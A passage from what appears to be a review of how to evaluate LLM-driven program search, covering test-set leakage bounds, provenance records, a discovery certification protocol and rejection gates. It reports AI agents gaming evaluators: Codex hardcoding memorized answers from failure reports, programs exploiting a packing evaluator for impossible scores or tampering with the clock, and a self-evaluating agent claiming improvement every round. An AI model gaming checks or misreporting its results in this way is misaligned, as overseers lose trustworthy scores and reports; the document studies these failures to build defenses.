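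Cheng and colleagues also credit case-by-case feedback for GEPA's success on four tasks that produce several results per candidate, including this one. GEPA had the best average on all four with GPT-5, but with Gemini 3 it led on only one and tied for the lead on another.

### Why a test set wears out

Statisticians studied this problem before LLM-driven search existed, under the name adaptive data analysis. If a researcher fixes 100 candidates before seeing any scores, a test set of moderate size can score all of them accurately. The usual guarantee of accuracy fails once later candidates depend on earlier scores.

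Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. An entrant submits 100 lists of random answers and learns only whether each list got more or less than half right. The entrant reverses every list that did worse than half, which makes every list slightly better than chance on this test, then answers each question by a majority vote of the lists. The vote adds up these small advantages, so the combined list gets about 60% of the test right, although the entrant knows nothing and would get 50% on any other questions.

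Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a defense for machine learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly against the same hidden labels. The Ladder stores the lowest error rate so far, $R$. If a new submission's error rate is below $R - \eta$, where $\eta$ is a fixed margin, the leaderboard rounds the new rate to a multiple of $\eta$, shows it, and stores it as $R$. Otherwise it shows the old $R$. With a margin of 0.05, nearly all the random lists would get the same number back, and the entrant could not tell which to reverse.

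The proof limits how many bits of information the leaderboard can reveal. An error rate can improve by the margin only about $1/\eta$ times, so a short record of those improvements contains everything the entrant has learned. Blum and Hardt calculate that 1,000 submissions with $\eta = 0.05$ reveal at most about 360 bits. For $k$ submissions and $n$ test cases, a suitable margin keeps the leaderboard's error to the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow as $\sqrt{k}$. Those are worst cases, and the two kinds of leaderboard gave nearly the same results on real submissions to one Kaggle competition, where entrants had overfitted little.

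*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Twenty parallel search agents with a Ladder each would need about twenty times as much data, so sharing one is better.

The reusable holdout, described in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), allows more feedback. The analyst can examine the training data freely but can query the holdout data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each query, Thresholdout compares the answers from the two datasets. If they are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. A search that doesn't overfit therefore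 uses little of the budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a stricter version for confirming hypotheses, which answers only yes or no.

### How far feedback can inflate a score

Gallego applies this reasoning to LLM-driven search. Suppose the evaluator draws $N$ cases at random and reuses them in every round. As before, $S(c)$ is a candidate's average score on those cases and $T(c)$ its expected score on a new case. Then, with probability at least $1 - \beta$, every candidate in the search satisfies

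$$T(c) \ge S(c) - r, \qquad r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible scores on one case, from lowest to highest, and $\beta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The leakage $k$ is the total number of bits of feedback. Each round adds $\log_2$ of the number of different messages the evaluator could have sent. The radius $r$ is the most by which a score can overstate the truth, apart from that risk. The proof has four steps:

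1. Fix the generator's random choices. Its next candidate then depends only on the feedback so far, so each possible history of feedback leads to one particular candidate.
2. With $k$ bits of feedback, there are at most $2^k$ such histories. Together with the starting program, the generator can therefore reach at most $2^{k+1}$ candidates.
3. This list of candidates doesn't depend on which cases the evaluator draws. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent samples, therefore applies to each one. The chance that $S(c)$ exceeds $T(c)$ by more than $r$ is at most $e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$, which equals $\beta/2^{k+1}$ for the $r$ above.
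4. Adding up these chances over the whole list gives at most $\beta$.

Take a search of ten rounds in which the evaluator reveals only whether each candidate beat the current best, so $k = 10$. With three configurations and $\beta = 0.05$,

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{11 \ln 2 + \ln 20}{6}} \approx 1.33B$$

No score can be inflated by more than $B$, so this guarantees nothing. Reducing $r$ to $0.1B$ takes about 530 configurations. The table also covers other kinds of feedback over the same ten rounds. Its last row applies Hoeffding's inequality to a single candidate, tested once on new cases after the search.

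| Feedback per round | Total bits | $r$ with 3 configurations | Configurations for $r = 0.1B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better or not | 10 | 1.33B | 530 |
| One score from 0 to 1, in hundredths | 67 | 2.9B | 2,500 |
| One score at full precision | 640 | 8.6B | 22,000 |
| Three speeds at full precision | 1,920 | 14.9B | 67,000 |
| No feedback, one final test | 0 | 0.71B | 150 |

In Gallego's GPU experiments, the generator received at least as much feedback as in the fourth row. The paper correctly concludes that the held-out test was the only measurement left, but a test on one held-out configuration has a radius of $1.22B$, so it can't guarantee anything by this standard either.

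The bit counts are also upper limits. A 64-bit number can carry 64 bits, but most digits of a timing are noise. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions a result by Russo and Zou that uses mutual information, a measure of how much the output of an analysis depends on the data. Mutual information would give a fairer figure, but it is hard to calculate for an LLM.

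### The matching lower bound

Gallego also proves that a much smaller radius would not be safe against every generator. Suppose there are 12 equally common kinds of case and the evaluator has drawn 48 cases. By chance, some kinds appear more often in the sample. An attacker groups the kinds into six pairs and, for each pair, submits a program that beats a reference program on one kind and loses to it by the same margin on the other. Whether the program beats the reference overall reveals which kind is more common in the sample. The attacker's final program does well on the more common kind in every pair and badly on the other.

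This program is no better than the reference on new cases. But if programs' scores can vary as widely as the theorem allows, six one-bit comparisons raise its measured score by at least 3 points out of 100 on average, and by about 14 in simulation. In general, the inflation grows as $\sqrt{k/N}$, the same rate as the upper bound.

The upper bound assumes that the evaluator draws its cases independently from the conditions of use and that the generator learns about them only through feedback. Three hand-picked configurations violate the first assumption, and a specification that names the test values violates the second, because it gives the generator information that $k$ doesn't include. The bound also requires scores with a limited range, so it doesn't apply to raw speed-ups. The lower bound assumes that a program can recognize which kind of case it is running on and behave differently for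 each, and that there are at least four times as many cases as kinds. Recognizing cases is realistic, since programs have to read their inputs. But the theorem describes a generator built to exploit the evaluator, so it doesn't predict how much an ordinary LLM will inflate its scores.

### An agent that memorized the answers

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening in an ordinary engineering task. A program had to take a noisy speech-recognition transcript of a Quran recitation, identify the verses, and divide the transcript by verse. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had three runs each, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. The score added up three kinds of error, so lower was better, and a program that did nothing scored 2.0. In the first study, the evaluator used the same 258 recordings in every round,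 and its failure report printed the correct verse numbers.

Claude Code and Codex developed the same general method. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average score of 0.078. Codex kept going and reached 0.007, but its final programs had between 19 and 41 verse numbers written into the code, and one program matched a particular garbled transcript directly to its verse. Claude Code's programs contained no such numbers. The Quran has 6,236 verses, so each correct verse number in the report could carry nearly 13 bits of information, compared with one bit for a pass or fail.

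In a second study, the researchers added a final test on 107 held-out recordings, told both agents about it, removed the correct answers from the failure report, and isolated the runs from each other. None of the final programs contained memorized verse numbers, but two of the three Codex programs still scored about 0.008 on the visible recordings and 0.08 to 0.09 on the held-out ones, so removing the answers had not stopped Codex from tuning its program to the recordings it could see.

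This tuning doesn't seem to have harmed the underlying method. On the held-out recordings, the combined error in detecting and splitting verses averaged 0.085 for Codex and 0.121 for Claude Code. Codex did worse than Claude Code on the full score only because one of its programs failed to reject one of the two held-out recordings that weren't recitation.

The disclosure probably explains only part of why the memorization ended. According to the paper's conclusion, "one paragraph of disclosure" ended it, but four things changed at once, as noted in the paper's own analysis. Withholding the answers left the agents with little to memorize, and the new test made memorization useless.

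Askarbekuly and colleagues recommend that failure reports show inputs and the program's own outputs, but never the correct answers. This is a good default. When a task such as sorting bank questions requires facts that appear only in the answers, the researcher can put those facts in the specification.

### Comparing the remedies

Coarser feedback reduces leakage directly, and the first reductions do almost no harm to the search. Rounding a score to the smallest gain that matters only removes digits that didn't help the generator. Further reductions can hurt performance. Without the extra measurements, Jitskit lost almost three-quarters of its throughput at 8 GB. If feedback has to be reduced, it should keep information about how the program behaves and drop details that identify test cases. The choice of earlier programs to show the generator is also feedback, even if the prompt contains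 no scores. Picking one parent out of ten can convey up to 3.3 bits of information.

Detailed feedback requires far less data if the evaluator draws new cases in every round, because feedback from earlier rounds then gives no information about which cases come next. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 265 new configurations in each of ten rounds keep every candidate's inflation below $0.1B$, again with $\beta = 0.05$. The total of 2,650 is five times the number required for one-bit feedback with reused data, but far below the 67,000 for three exact speeds. For a fair comparison, the current best must also run on the new cases. This is practical when software can generate the inputs, but not when the only data are a few months of recorded traces.

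To expose a shortcut, new data also have to violate the assumption it relies on. On one recorded workload, a Jitskit agent left out the hash function that a general-purpose data store uses to locate records, because the keys were consecutive whole numbers. More traffic with consecutive keys would not have revealed the omission. An auditing agent found it by renumbering the keys at random, and the repair reduced throughput by 17%.

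A final test used only once protects the reported result no matter how much feedback the search received, and it needs only about 150 configurations for the same margin. But it comes too late to guide the search, so a team may not discover until the end that it has spent its budget on overfitted candidates.

Another remedy is to separate the score that selects candidates from the report that helps improve them. Wang and colleagues do this in SimAuthor, which searches for simulators of medical recordings. A single score determines which program to revise, and the model decides what to change using a report on how simulated signals differ from real ones. Without the report, the final score fell on all six tasks. The largest drop was from 0.557 to 0.152, and the smallest was from 0.672 to 0.609. But the score and the report use the same few dozen recordings, so the report still leaks information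 about the data used for scoring.

Using different workloads for diagnosis and selection would remove that leak. The generator could then receive full logs, and even correct answers, for the diagnostic workloads, but only "better" or "not better" for the selection workloads. Only those one-bit results would count toward $k$ for the selection score. *Auditing LLM Program Search for Bermudan Stopping with Primal–Dual Certificates* (2026) also divides its data by purpose, in a search for programs that decide when to exercise a financial option. During the search, the agent receives only a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of each program's improvement. A second set of data supports feedback and selection. The researchers then freeze their choice and test 37 programs on new contracts and random seeds.

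With enough data, it is probably best to give the generator detailed feedback on diagnostic workloads, one-bit or rounded scores on separate selection workloads, and no information about a final test. If there isn't enough data for all three, the final test should take priority. Overfitting during the search then wastes time and money, but the team is less likely to report a gain that isn't real.

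## Provenance: where a candidate and its score came from

A final test on unseen data can establish that a program works, but not that the search discovered it. A published solution that the LLM remembers from its training data would pass too. Provenance has to answer three separate questions:

- Did this evaluator, run on this candidate, produce this score?
- Did the search find the candidate, or did the model already know the answer?
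- How much did the search's own measurements contribute to the result?

For the published sorting network described earlier, the score was genuine, but the agent had not searched for the answer.

### The record behind a score

Suppose a report states that a new program is 1.9 times as fast as the old one. Between the test and the report, someone may have edited the program, repaired the evaluator, updated a library or left out four slower runs. Each item in a good record lets a reader rule out one of these possibilities.

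| Item in the record | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Hash of the candidate | The published program differs from the tested one |
| Hash of the evaluator and its settings | The score comes from another version, such as one without a completeness check |
| Hash of the workloads and expected answers | Someone changed or removed cases between two scores |
| Versions of the compiler, libraries, model and prompts | A software update caused the gain |
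| Random seeds, chosen in advance | The researcher picked a lucky seed |
| Hardware and operating conditions | A faster or less busy machine caused the gain |
| Raw outputs and timings | Someone made a mistake in averaging or copying |
| Every run that started, including failed and abandoned ones | The report shows only the lucky runs |
| Who could write to the record | The generator or candidate altered its own evidence |

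SplitBench computes a hash, or digest, of each file, and in practice any change to the file changes its hash. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 36 optimization tasks for agents, uses hashes to protect files that agents must not edit, and gives a score of zero for any unauthorized change. *AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that revise their own tools during a task. It archives the exact contents of each version and rejects different contents under the same version number, so a test of version 3 always refers to the same code.

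A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not that anyone ran them. The evaluator should therefore compute the hash when it runs the candidate and store it where the generator can't write. A generator that can edit both the candidate and the recorded hash could replace the candidate and update the hash to match.

Even the name of the model can be wrong. In experiments reported in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the software sometimes requested "claude-sonnet-4-6", but this was only a local label, and the requests went to DeepSeek models. The researchers identified the model from the provider's replies instead. For one model, the provider gave no revision number, so readers can't tell from the record exactly which weights produced the results.

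Failed and abandoned runs belong in the record because a reader needs to know how many candidates had a chance to pass by luck.

Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, count a run as evidence only if its record identifies the task, the agent and the software versions, and contains a complete trace and a final verdict. Their main release includes 930 rows of results and excludes 1,184 (56%). Many of the excluded rows are trial runs and diagnostics never meant as evidence, so the 56% is not a failure rate. In a separate study of web agents, the ranking of the controllers reversed between clean and stressed conditions in all 12 comparable settings, so a record would need to include the operating conditions to explain which controller won.

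### Tests written after seeing the candidate

If an AI model writes the tests, the record should also show when it wrote them and which candidates it had access to. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) question the common assumption that a model's tests are independent evidence about code that the same model wrote.

A set of tests can be unfair to one candidate even if every test is correct. Suppose program A handles leap years badly and program B handles time zones badly. A model that sees A's weak leap-year code might write four tests of leap years and one of time zones, so A passes one test and B passes four. If the model had seen B instead, it might have written four tests of time zones and one of leap years, and A would have won. The specification supports all ten tests. The bias can also favor the program the model sees, because the model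 may treat that program's code as the specification and write tests that confirm its mistakes.

A small experiment on 16 software requirements tested whether the winner between two programs depends on which one is visible during test writing. The researchers kept the same pair of programs for each requirement and changed only which one was visible. The winner reversed on 5 of the 16 requirements. The effect remained when the researchers counted only valid tests, but its direction varied between requirements. With so few requirements, a 95% interval for the reversal rate runs from about 11% to 59%, so the experiment shows that reversals happen but can't establish how common they are.

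The same work found that letting the model see a faulty program when writing tests raised the share of planted defects its valid tests caught from 37.5% to 53.4%. It therefore makes sense to use such tests to find bugs, and to choose the winner with a shared set of tests fixed before the search. If a bug-finding test exposes a fault that matters, it can join the shared set, but every candidate still in contention, including the current best, then has to run the new set. Looking equally hard for faults in each finalist reduces the remaining bias.

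Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) use a method that can help explain such effects. They alter programs in two ways, changing either what the program does or only how the code looks, and compare the tests that a model writes. If the tests get worse after a cosmetic change, the model was relying on the appearance of the code.

### When a known answer is a fault

The sorting network comes from an AutoLab task that starts with a standard 16-input network of 80 comparisons and aims to reduce that number. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts everything else, so testing all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such sequences proves that it works. But Dobbelaere's public web page, *Sorting networks optimized for worst case swap count*, lists a 16-input network with 60 comparisons, and Shao and colleagues found no sign of an independent search in the record of the agent's run.

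Shao and colleagues call the score misleading because they think the task tests search. The task's own description is less clear, since Xu and colleagues write that a good solution requires either reproducing published layouts or searching carefully. By that standard, the agent did what the task allowed. However, the task's name, "discover_sorting", makes people more likely to read a full score as evidence of discovery.

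The scoring scale adds another problem. Full marks at 60 comparisons imply that a network with $m$ comparisons scores

$$\min\left(1, \frac{80 - m}{80 - 60}\right)$$

AutoLab describes a network with 60 comparisons as optimal, but the standard proven lower bound is 55. A network with 59 comparisons would be a new record, yet it would score 1.0, the same as a copied network with 60.

The online transaction scheduling result is harder to judge. The search by Cheng and colleagues began with random schedules, tried ordering transactions by length and grouping them by their number of writes, and eventually arrived at Shortest Makespan First. This rule draws a few waiting transactions at random, schedules the one that adds least to the total time, and repeats. It comes from a 2024 paper that was probably in the model's training data, so the model may have recalled it. The gradual path suggests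 discovery but doesn't establish it, since a model may need several rounds of feedback to recognize which known rule fits the problem.

Cheng and colleagues are less worried about their offline scheduler, because they know of no earlier solution for that setting. This is a good reason to think the program as a whole is new, though its parts are familiar and one resembles the Borda count, an old voting method. Combining known parts in a new way is still a contribution, as long as the claim is about the combination.

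Ideas can also come from the researchers. On EPLB, a search with a general prompt stalled after 12 iterations. Cheng and colleagues then added a hint about proportional allocation, which led the model to Hamilton's method, an eighteenth-century rule for dividing US congressional seats among the states. On Cloudcast, a suggestion to send data through a shared tree raised the score by 48%. A record of every prompt and hint, with the time each was added, shows which ideas a person supplied.

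Whether a known answer is acceptable depends on what is claimed about it. A company can use a published rule if it credits the source and has the right to use the code. Rediscovering a known answer can also help check that the evaluator recognizes a good solution. A known answer is a problem when someone presents it as new or as evidence that an AI system can make discoveries. It also spoils comparisons between search methods, because a model that recalls the answer in the first round makes any method look good.

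Shao and colleagues recommend testing discovery on a new or unpublished problem with the reference solution withheld. Another option is to repeat the search with a model trained before the answer was published, although an older model may also be worse at searching.

### The Discovery Certification Protocol

A literature search can reveal that someone has published an answer, but not whether the model could have produced it without any experiments. Ning and colleagues designed the Discovery Certification Protocol to test this directly. It has five steps:

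1. **Registration.** Before the run, the researchers fix the task, model, tools, budget, baseline, selection rule and statistical thresholds. They also list the starting information, which keeps it separate from anything the agent later learns through its own measurements.
2. **Freezing the result.** The agent does its research, and the registered rule selects one final output before anyone sees the final scores.
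3. **Sealed scoring.** The evaluator scores that output on data the agent has not seen. The output must beat the baseline by a registered minimum, after allowing for statistical uncertainty.
4. **Recovery attempts.** Fresh agents try to reach the same score with the same model, starting information, tools and budget, plus any web pages that the original agent read. They don't receive its run history or any new measurements. If the original scored $x$, a valid output that scores at least $x - \varepsilon$ is a recovery, whatever method produced it. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is a small difference that the researchers registered as unimportant.
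5. **Truthful and neutral feedback.** This step is optional. Pairs of fresh agents continue from the same saved point. One agent in each pair receives the true results of its experiments, and the other receives messages without any measurements. The difference in their success estimates the effect of the feedback. A separate set of tasks with known answers checks whether two kinds of neutral message lead to the same results.

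A result passes the "Core" part of the protocol if it passes sealed scoring, no fresh agent recovers it, and the number of attempts is large enough. A single recovery refutes the claim. An "Evidence" pass also requires a clear benefit from truthful feedback.

The fresh agents use the same model, so they share whatever it has memorized. The published sorting network would probably fail at step 4, since a fresh agent could write it out without searching. But a pass doesn't establish that a result is new to the world, because the model may be unable to recall a published answer and then find it by experiment. Ning and colleagues leave it to a separate review to determine who found a result first.

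### What zero recoveries in 96 attempts can establish

Suppose each fresh attempt has the same probability $p$ of recovering the result, independently of the others. The probability that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were large, 96 failures in a row would be very unlikely, so the audit rules out every $p$ for which that probability is below a chosen error rate $\alpha$. The largest remaining value satisfies

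$$(1-p)^n = \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

With 96 attempts and an error rate of 0.01,

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.01^{1/96} \approx 0.0468$$

Ning and colleagues required a bound of at most 0.05, for which 90 attempts would have been enough.

The bound applies to one attempt at the registered budget. If the true probability were 4.68%, a person who made 15 attempts would recover the result at least once about half the time. If the recovery rate were 1%, an audit of 96 attempts would produce no recoveries 38% of the time, but an audit of 384 attempts would produce none only 2% of the time. A claimant whose result can occasionally be recovered therefore has a reason to prefer a small audit, so registration has to fix the number of attempts in advance.

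### Yacht and Ionosphere

The protocol's two main tests on real data use Yacht, a dataset of hull shapes and speeds, and Ionosphere, a dataset of radar returns. In each task, an agent studies how four on-or-off choices, such as whether to rescale the data, affect the accuracy of a prediction program. The agent starts with the results for two of the 16 possible combinations, measures eight more and predicts the other six. The score reflects how accurately the completed table reproduces the 32 effects of changing a single choice, and a perfect score is 1.

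| | Yacht | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 0 | 0.099 |
| Score of the audited result | 0.768 | 0.655 |
| Score needed for a recovery | 0.718 | 0.605 |
| Best of 96 fresh agents | 0.464 | 0.417 |
| Recoveries with truthful feedback | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Recoveries with neutral feedback | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Both results passed the Core part, with no recoveries and a bound of 0.0468. Both were inconclusive on Evidence, which required the lower end of a 99% interval for the feedback effect to reach 30 percentage points. The interval ran from −8 to 57 points for Yacht and from 9 to 78 for Ionosphere. The Ionosphere interval excludes zero, so it is fair evidence that feedback helped, but it is too imprecise to meet the registered standard. The checks on neutral messages also fell short, because one Yacht agent altered a protected observation and the Ionosphere interval was slightly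 too wide.

In the truthful-feedback row, a fresh agent that could take its own measurements reached the Yacht level in only 30% of trials, so the original run's success was probably somewhat lucky.

### How much the audits support

The audits are good evidence that the results depended on measurements, but the absence of recoveries is weak evidence of how well the agents reasoned from them. The evaluator wrote the original agent's eight measured values directly into its table, while the fresh agents had to guess those values as well as the other six. To measure the effect of the insertion alone, Ning and colleagues filled the remaining six entries with an average. This scored 0.299 on Yacht and 0.426 on Ionosphere, and the Ionosphere score was higher than that of any of the 96 fresh agents. The original agents' predictions then added 0.469 and 0.229.

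The control tests were also easy. In each audit, 45 agents had to copy a marker from a file and finish, and all of them succeeded. This shows that the agents could read and write files, but not that they could complete the task when given enough information. The bound is also narrow in scope because every attempt on a task used the same model and starting materials.

A more controlled audit, in which an agent chose indexes for a database, gave clearer results. The chosen indexes cut the database's work by 88.55%. None of 96 fresh agents reproduced this result. Agents that continued from the saved point succeeded in all 30 attempts with truthful feedback, but never with neutral feedback. On a packing problem, however, a fresh agent without the run history scored 0.936, slightly above the original's 0.935, which refuted the claim that the history was needed.

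In a further test, Dry Bean, one fresh agent created an extra file, which made the audit inconclusive under the original rules. After the recovery attempts had been scored, the researchers relaxed the rule, and the result passed both parts. They label this pass exploratory and report both decisions. Readers could not compare the two if the record held only the final one.

The researchers ran and checked all of these audits themselves. The full protocol requires an independent authority to approve the registration, hold the sealed test and countersign the outcome. No such authority took part and, according to every record, no formal certificate was issued.

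Cost will limit the protocol's use. The database audit cost $61.13, about 200 times the original agent's $0.30. If an EPLB search costs $15, 96 recovery attempts with the same budget each would cost up to $1,440. But an auditor can stop at the first recovery, so known answers are often cheap to expose. If a model recalls an answer in half of its attempts, five attempts will reveal it 97% of the time.

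## Who may reject a candidate, and on what grounds

A check on a candidate achieves little unless someone can reject the candidate for failing it. Similarly, showing that a model merely recalled an answer is of little use unless someone can then withdraw the claim of discovery. A check has authority to reject if failing it can exclude a candidate regardless of the candidate's score.

AdaEvolve's schedule that included only 3 of 300 transactions scored 21,277, while the best complete schedule scored 4,386. If a completeness check had detected the missing transactions, the evaluator could have responded in several ways.

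| Response | Effect on the schedule | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log a warning | It keeps its score | It becomes a parent and wins the search |
| Lower its score | It may fall in the ranking | It still wins if the reduction is less than 16,891 points |
| Exclude it from the search | It can't be a parent or appear in prompts | Someone takes the highest score from the log and reports it |
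| Exclude it from reported results | Nobody can present it as the winner | Its descendants, which may also drop transactions, fill later rounds |

A fault this serious calls for both kinds of exclusion.

### Gates in three search frameworks

The three frameworks that Cheng and colleagues compared in 2025 had different rules for rejecting programs. OpenEvolve did not require programs to be correct. It ran the full evaluation on each program and archived those with higher scores, so only a low score could keep an invalid program out. GEPA first required a program to improve performance on a small batch of cases, a test that a program that skips work may pass easily. ShinkaEvolve built new programs only from correct ones.

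ShinkaEvolve's rule is the strictest, but it depends on the evaluator's definition of "correct". The original transaction check looked only for repeats, so it would have passed the three-transaction schedule. OpenEvolve, which has no gate, had the most first places in the comparison, but this is little evidence against gates because the frameworks differ in many other ways and each setting had only three runs.

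A check can be part of the framework or part of the evaluator. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves that moving a check from one to the other doesn't change which tasks have an acceptable solution, as long as the check can still reject the same candidates. An evaluator that can only lower scores doesn't meet that condition.

### When a false gain outbids a penalty

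If the evaluator subtracts a penalty $P$ from an invalid candidate's score, the candidate still beats a valid one whenever its original score was higher by more than $P$. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, for example, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) searched for ways to pack 26 circles into a unit square, scoring each packing by the sum of the radii. The best valid packings scored about 2.636, but some programs exploited the evaluator and scored more than 10 billion. Subtracting 100,000 would have left those programs far ahead, whereas replacing their scores with −100,000 would have put them last.

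Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends replacing the score of any program that fails basic validation, for instance because it doesn't compile or breaks a security policy. The evaluator returns a large negative score, such as −10,000 or −100,000, and AlphaEvolve ignores the program. The advice on correctness tests is less consistent. The guide suggests the same large negative scores to counter reward hacking, but it also recommends partial credit, such as 0.8 for passing four out of five tests, and soft penalties even for hard limits. Partial credit gives the search more guidance than a plain failure, but it is risky when the evaluator adds it to a performance score that an exploit can inflate.

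One way to keep the guidance without that risk is to ignore the performance of invalid candidates:

$$S(c) = \begin{cases} 1 + M(c) & \text{if } c \text{ passes every check} \\ q(c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $M(c) \ge 0$ is the performance metric and $q(c)$ is the share of checks passed, which is below 1 for any invalid candidate. A program that passes four of five checks scores 0.8, even if its measured performance is 10 billion, and every valid program scores at least 1. This scoring works only for faults that the checks detect.

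A low score also doesn't remove a candidate from the search. Under the rank-based rule described earlier, with $\alpha = 1$, the worst of ten stored programs still becomes the parent 3.4% of the time. In OpenEvolve, an invalid program that is alone in its cell stays there until a similar program scores higher.

### Repairing failed candidates

The case for keeping invalid candidates is that they may contain good ideas. Cheng and colleagues tested this by adding automatic retries to OpenEvolve. On the table-reordering task, one program hit the 600-second time limit, but after a repair it ran in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. On transaction scheduling, fixing a syntax error raised the final score by a factor of 1.1.

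Cheng and colleagues conclude that a search should keep failed programs, either with low scores or in a repair loop. Their two examples support only the repair loop. In both, the model corrected the failed program directly, so the search never had to select the failed version over valid programs as a parent.

EvoCast, the forecasting system from Xu and colleagues, provides more evidence for repairing programs that fail. In a test with 30 prescribed changes to forecasting models, 29 eventually passed. The reported repair rate implies that only 7 passed at the first attempt and that repair fixed 22 of the other 23. Discarding each program at its first failure would have lost about three-quarters of the successes. In its longer research runs, EvoCast returns the error to the same coding agent up to three times per round. The agent may fix the code but may not change the idea under test, which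 files it may edit or the rule for comparing models.

How to handle a faulty program depends on the fault. A timeout or syntax error is weak evidence against the idea behind a program, so the program can go into a repair queue, without a rank, and be fully evaluated again once it runs. A program that tampers with the clock gets its score from the exploit. Showing it to the generator would teach the exploit, so it should be kept in a separate store that only the evaluator's maintainers can read.

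### Self-evaluation, a model judge and an external check

Somebody or something has to decide whether a candidate passes, and the generator is a poor choice. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this in a small pilot in July 2026. An agent edited a website's sign-up pages over six rounds, and a simulator that it could not reach calculated how many visitors would sign up. The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change:

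- **Self-evaluation:** the agent's own report decided.
- **Model judge:** a stronger model read the files, the changes and its own past verdicts, but not the sign-up count. Its instructions were to reject by default.
- **External check:** a program accepted a change only if the sign-up count rose.

Each arrangement had three runs, for a total of 18 decisions. The error counts below follow from the published rates, and the sign-up figures are averages that started at 33.3.

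| Who decided | Useless or harmful changes accepted | Improvements rejected | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Model judge | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| External check | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement every time, so its reports could not distinguish improvements from failures. The external check could not make an error, because errors were defined by the same count it used. The judge's mistakes are more informative. For example, it accepted a new page section with a list of benefits, which looked like sound practice but reduced sign-ups by 23.

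Success on a control task meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as having exactly three sign-up steps. The same judge made no errors there, while self-evaluation still accepted changes that achieved nothing. The judge therefore probably erred on the main task because it lacked evidence rather than because it reasoned poorly. The pilot is too small to give precise rates, since 3 wrongful rejections out of 8 are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 76%. But the contrast between the tasks is a good reason to give a judge the measured results as well as the code.

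When the agent learned only whether the external check had accepted the change, final sign-ups averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 average with full feedback.

### Three ways to separate the judge from the generator

EvoCast gives authority to ordinary programs. LLM agents propose ideas and write code, and a fixed chain then decides what happens to it:

1. A boundary check confirms that the agent changed only permitted files.
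2. Another program builds the official candidate from those files.
3. The standard evaluator trains and scores it.
4. A promotion gate compares it with the current best model over several random seeds.
5. A final program records the outcome and replaces the current best only if the gate accepted the candidate.

The record labels a candidate "rejected" if it ran properly but didn't improve the score, and "failed" if it never produced a valid result. This keeps a coding error from counting as evidence against an idea.

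Xu and colleagues tested the chain by removing what they call "authority-controlled execution". This removed only the limits on which files the agent could edit, and the promotion gate stayed in place. The forecasting error rose from 0.163 to 0.185, and the cost of the run rose from $0.78 to $7.88. The gate accepted nothing, so 0.185 is the error of the starting model. The experiment suggests that edit limits keep an agent focused. It can't show what happens without a gate, so it is weaker support for the authority to reject than it seems.

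Fixed rules can't anticipate every exploit, so Vesper, the search system from Ishibashi and colleagues, adds a second agent that reads each program after scoring. If the agent judges that a program exploits the evaluator, Vesper bars it from becoming a parent. In the circle-packing searches, the agent flagged 7.8% or 16.6% of programs from GPT-5.2-Codex, depending on the setup, and none from the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, which is plausible, but their evidence comes from two models on one task, with two runs per setup and no independent check of the flags.

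The paper also reports that the reviewer improved the stronger model's results, but its table shows no improvement. The model's best valid score was 2.63599 in both setups without the reviewer, and 2.63599 in one and 2.63110 in the other with it. The cheaper model did worse with the reviewer in both setups. Reviewing also used part of the token budget, so the searches produced fewer programs (338 instead of 452 in one setup).

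Rejecting any candidate whose 26 radii add up to more than $\sqrt{26/\pi} \approx 2.88$ would have caught the largest false scores with almost no computation. Radii with a larger sum are impossible because the circles' total area would exceed the area of the unit square. A model reviewer is most useful for exploits that simple rules like this can't catch.

Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, let a control loop overrule an agent's choice of candidate after the agent has finished. Their agent searched for a better wildfire formula in a model of the world's vegetation. Two candidates had overall scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference within the noise. In boreal forests, the higher-scoring candidate lowered the regional score by 0.086, while the other lowered it by 0.004. The control loop demoted the top scorer and accepted the other.

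The loop also reopened searches that the agent had declared finished. In one case the extra work left the baseline in place, so the pressure to continue didn't produce a false success. The clearest evidence for the demotion comes from one run. The judge that advised the loop was the same model as the agent, GPT-5.5, so both may miss the same problems. Once people know that boreal forests matter, a fixed limit on regional losses could serve the same purpose more predictably.

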